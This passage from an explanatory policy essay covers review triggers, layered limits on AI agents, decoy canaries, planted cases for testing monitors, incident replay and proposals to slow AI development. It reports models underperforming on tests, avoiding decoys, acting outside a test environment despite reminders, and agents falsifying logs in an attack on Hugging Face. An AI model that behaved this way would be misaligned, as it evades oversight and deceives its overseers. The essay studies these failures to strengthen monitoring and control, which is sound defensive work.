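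A trigger must come early enough to leave time to act. Let L be the longest delay between a model passing the threshold and the developer having safeguards in place, and let d be the time in which the relevant capability doubles. The threshold should then be no higher than

dangerous level / 2^(L/d)

If a developer tests every month and needs two months to prepare, up to three months (L) can pass between a model crossing the threshold and the developer being ready. If capability doubles every four months, the threshold should be at most 59 per cent of the dangerous level. If it doubles every two months instead, the limit falls to 35 per cent.

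The formula assumes steady growth, but models improve in jumps. Claude Opus 4.6 had more than twice the estimated time horizon of a model released two and a half months earlier. A jump of that size could take a developer from just below the 59 per cent threshold to well above the dangerous level, though from the 35 per cent threshold it would not quite reach that level. For many risks, nobody knows what the dangerous level is.

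Somebody also has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. METR raised this point about Anthropic's July models. When METR published its review in November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish in the coming weeks its own account of where it stood, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If the threshold is vague, people can spend more time disputing whether the review should have started than the review itself takes.

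Amodei's proposal from June 2026 would move the decision from companies to the state, which would be a large improvement. According to The Decoder, he wants qualified third parties to test powerful models for dangerous abilities before release, with a government agency able to block or withdraw a model, and he cites the Federal Aviation Administration as an example. But testing only before release would be too late for some incidents. One of the models behind the attack on Hugging Face had not been released, so a test required only for release would not have covered it. Triggers should therefore apply to internal use too.

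Both kinds of trigger depend on tests accurately measuring what the model can do. If a model recognises a test and performs below its ability, it may not set off the review. That is a reason to keep a fixed review date as a fallback and to monitor what the model does in ordinary work.

### Limits in layers, and tests of the people watching

Developers can reduce their dependence on such results by limiting what an agent can do if the assessment is wrong. The October 2026 guidance from US agencies assumes that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". According to the National Law Review, the guidance therefore recommends several layers of protection. An agent should have only the access its task requires and run in an environment that the operator discards after one use. It should be able to reach only approved addresses, through a gateway that staff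 monitor. The operator should be able to stop it quickly.

The gateway can stay the same when the developer replaces the model, but a more capable model may get around it, so one layer is not enough. Extra layers help only if a single fault can't disable them all, as with an airliner's backup systems.

The guidance also recommends canaries, which are decoys that no legitimate task would involve, such as a false password in a place the agent has no reason to look. If anyone uses the password, staff know that something has crossed a boundary, without having to judge the agent's intentions. However, a model may avoid a password it identifies as a likely decoy, so an untouched canary is weaker evidence than a used one.

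These alarms help only if the staff who receive them react. Airports face the same problem, since a security officer may go years without seeing a bomb. Many use a system called threat image projection, which sometimes adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Officers who stop the bag then learn that the image was fake, and those who let it through learn what they missed. Managers learn how often each officer notices the images, and the officers see enough weapons to keep looking carefully. There was no such help for the volunteers who missed so many rare tools in Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's experiment.

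An artificial image tests only how well a screener searches the screen. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Some of those attempts tested other steps, such as hand searches of passengers. Airports need both kinds of test, because screeners can score well on artificial images even if other parts of the checkpoint fail.

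An AI developer could similarly mix records of past breaches into the records its monitoring software reads. It could also test the staff by following each planted case until somebody stopped the agent or dismissed the alarm. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about training tasks, which a test of the software alone would not have revealed.

Planted cases are also easy to produce in large numbers. Monitors that catch all of 59 planted cases probably catch at least 95 per cent of similar ones, by the same calculation as for Anthropic's search. To support a claim of 99 per cent, they would have to catch all of 299. The developer could repeat the measurement whenever it changed the monitor or the model.

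In a related exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI has also let METR stress-test a monitor and has provisionally agreed to another assessment. A skilled attacker can find weaknesses that tests copied from old breaches would not reveal, but three weeks of one person's work is a small sample. The federal guidance recommends that developers attack their own monitors and treat the text a monitor reads as a possible attack on it.

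Planted cases resemble breaches that somebody has already imagined. If the next model hides its actions in a new way, the old cases will overstate how well monitoring works, so the developer has to add new cases as it finds new methods of hiding. An AI monitor may also notice that a planted record is artificial and examine it more carefully than usual. Testers could reduce this problem by copying real records and changing as little as possible.

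Too many drills can make staff assume that a real alarm is another drill. Airports deal with this by telling officers that an image was false as soon as they have acted on it, but not before. The same rule would suit AI, with staff stopping the agent first and learning afterwards whether the case was real.

### Replaying what the agent did

When an alarm is real, investigators can restart the agent shortly before its mistake and change one thing, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude Mythos 5's attack through PyPI. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did little to restrain the model. When the researchers added such evidence just before the model committed to its plan, the share of re-runs in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it still acted outside its test environment in about 45 per cent of re-runs, much the same share as without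 the added evidence.

The researchers then inserted a reminder to leave alone anything not named in the task. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90 per cent of re-runs when the reminder came immediately before its next step, 55 per cent when there was one step in between, and 40 per cent when there were three. This suggests that the model's own recent activity quickly outweighed the instruction, so a single warning at the start of a long task may do little. An engineer could use this result straight away, without a theory of how AI might cause a catastrophe.

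Participants in NIST's workshop on AI incidents warned that investigators may not be able to reproduce an incident. AI models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can diverge after the first sentence. Websites may also have changed since the incident, other people may have acted, and the developer may have deleted the model.

Investigators may fail to reproduce a serious failure by chance alone. If an attack happens once in 10,000 runs, they have only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it in 100 fresh runs. They would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance, by the rule of three. A developer that tried 100 times and saw nothing might wrongly conclude that the problem had gone.

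Restarting the model near the decision avoids most of this difficulty, because the unlikely early steps have already happened. But the 45 per cent figure for Mythos 5 applies only once the model has reached that point. It doesn't measure how often the model would get there, so we can infer little from it about how common such attacks would be.

Another weakness is that a different Claude model invented the replies from the internet in the longer re-runs, and real websites might not have given those replies. Some re-runs started after Mythos 5 had already begun to misbehave, and it may have continued partly for that reason. Anthropic used AI models to classify the results and could not check them all by hand. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than the individual percentages, because classification errors would probably affect both conditions.

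Replay is also harder when many agents act together. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and each could respond to messages from others. To replay the attack, investigators would have to reconstruct what each agent read and when, using logs that some of the agents had falsified. They might still learn something by restarting a single agent with the messages it had received.

Investigators can replay an incident only if someone has kept the necessary records and software. According to the National Law Review, the federal guidance recommends that developers preserve the model, its intermediate versions and records that the agent can't alter. It also recommends replaying the agent's recorded actions against the repaired safeguards before restarting work. This replay works even if the agent would never take the same path again, because it tests whether the repaired safeguards would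 have caught the recorded actions.

Keeping every record may mean keeping customers' private information, and MeriTalk reports that participants in the workshop saw a conflict between protecting that information and preserving evidence. They also warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can respond. Replay begins after the damage, so it can't help people respond in time.

### Slowing development until institutions catch up

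All these mechanisms try to work within the pace of change. The alternative is to change the pace, as AI company employees argued in a July 2026 letter. A month earlier, Amodei had described the problem in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In his September essay, he called on the industry to slow down. His plan began with embedded evaluators, followed by agreements between companies and then between countries.

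Callaway's valve arm stayed bent for eighteen months without anyone noticing. In that time, a time horizon that doubles every four months would grow 23-fold. AI development would have to be four and a half times slower to keep that growth to a single doubling. To allow only one doubling between ten-yearly reviews like those in the nuclear industry, it would have to be 30 times slower, and nobody is proposing a slowdown that large.

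Slowing AI development could still make close supervision much more effective, even if it never made AI as stable as a reactor. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report came out 113 days after the date it applied to. If the time horizon doubled about once a year, it would grow by only about a quarter in that time. Slowing to that pace from a doubling every four months would mean developing AI about three times more slowly, or about six times more slowly if the pace has since doubled.

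A slowdown in AI would help only if governments used the time for work such as establishing a right of access and passing a reporting law. American nuclear regulators used the years after Three Mile Island to change their rules and place inspectors at every site. If AI development paused briefly and then resumed its old pace, governments would face the same problem a few months later.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Trump has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and Formosa Deportiva describes him as unwilling to impede an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market. Delay has real drawbacks, including later medical advances if AI brings them. It may also do little for safety if careful developers slow down while others overtake them. Amodei's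 plan seeks agreement between countries to prevent this, but a government that distrusts its rivals has reason to doubt they would comply.

Other critics suspect the leading companies of protecting themselves from competition. Complying with rules costs a small firm proportionately more, and a slowdown could preserve the leaders' advantage. Supporters reply that recent laws exempt small developers. California and New York apply certain provisions only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. But startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden, according to Lawfare.

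In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha answers the charge of self-interest by pointing out that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. This is decent evidence that he is sincere, but a sincere proposal can still favour his company. The form of the rule matters more than his sincerity. A licence with high fixed costs would mostly burden newcomers, whereas a limit that applied only above a certain capability would restrict the leaders first.

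*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, takes this second approach. *Coordinated Pausing* would have developers pause when a model failed an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, and resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds. It sets out four versions:

1. each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure;
2. developers agree together to pause under certain conditions;
3. a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails;
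4. the law requires developers to run the evaluations and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

The voluntary version is the easiest to start, but also to abandon. An agreement among competitors to hold back products could break antitrust law unless the government permitted it. A legal duty avoids the antitrust problem and binds reluctant companies, but it needs political support that the Trump administration has so far withheld.

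Any version that limits the pace of progress also needs a way to measure it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. With a range that wide, a company accused of breaking an agreement could choose the analysis that cleared it.

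Inspectors would need the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. Inspectors bound by confidentiality could see the evidence without publishing it, as bank supervisors do, but the public would then have to trust their conclusions.
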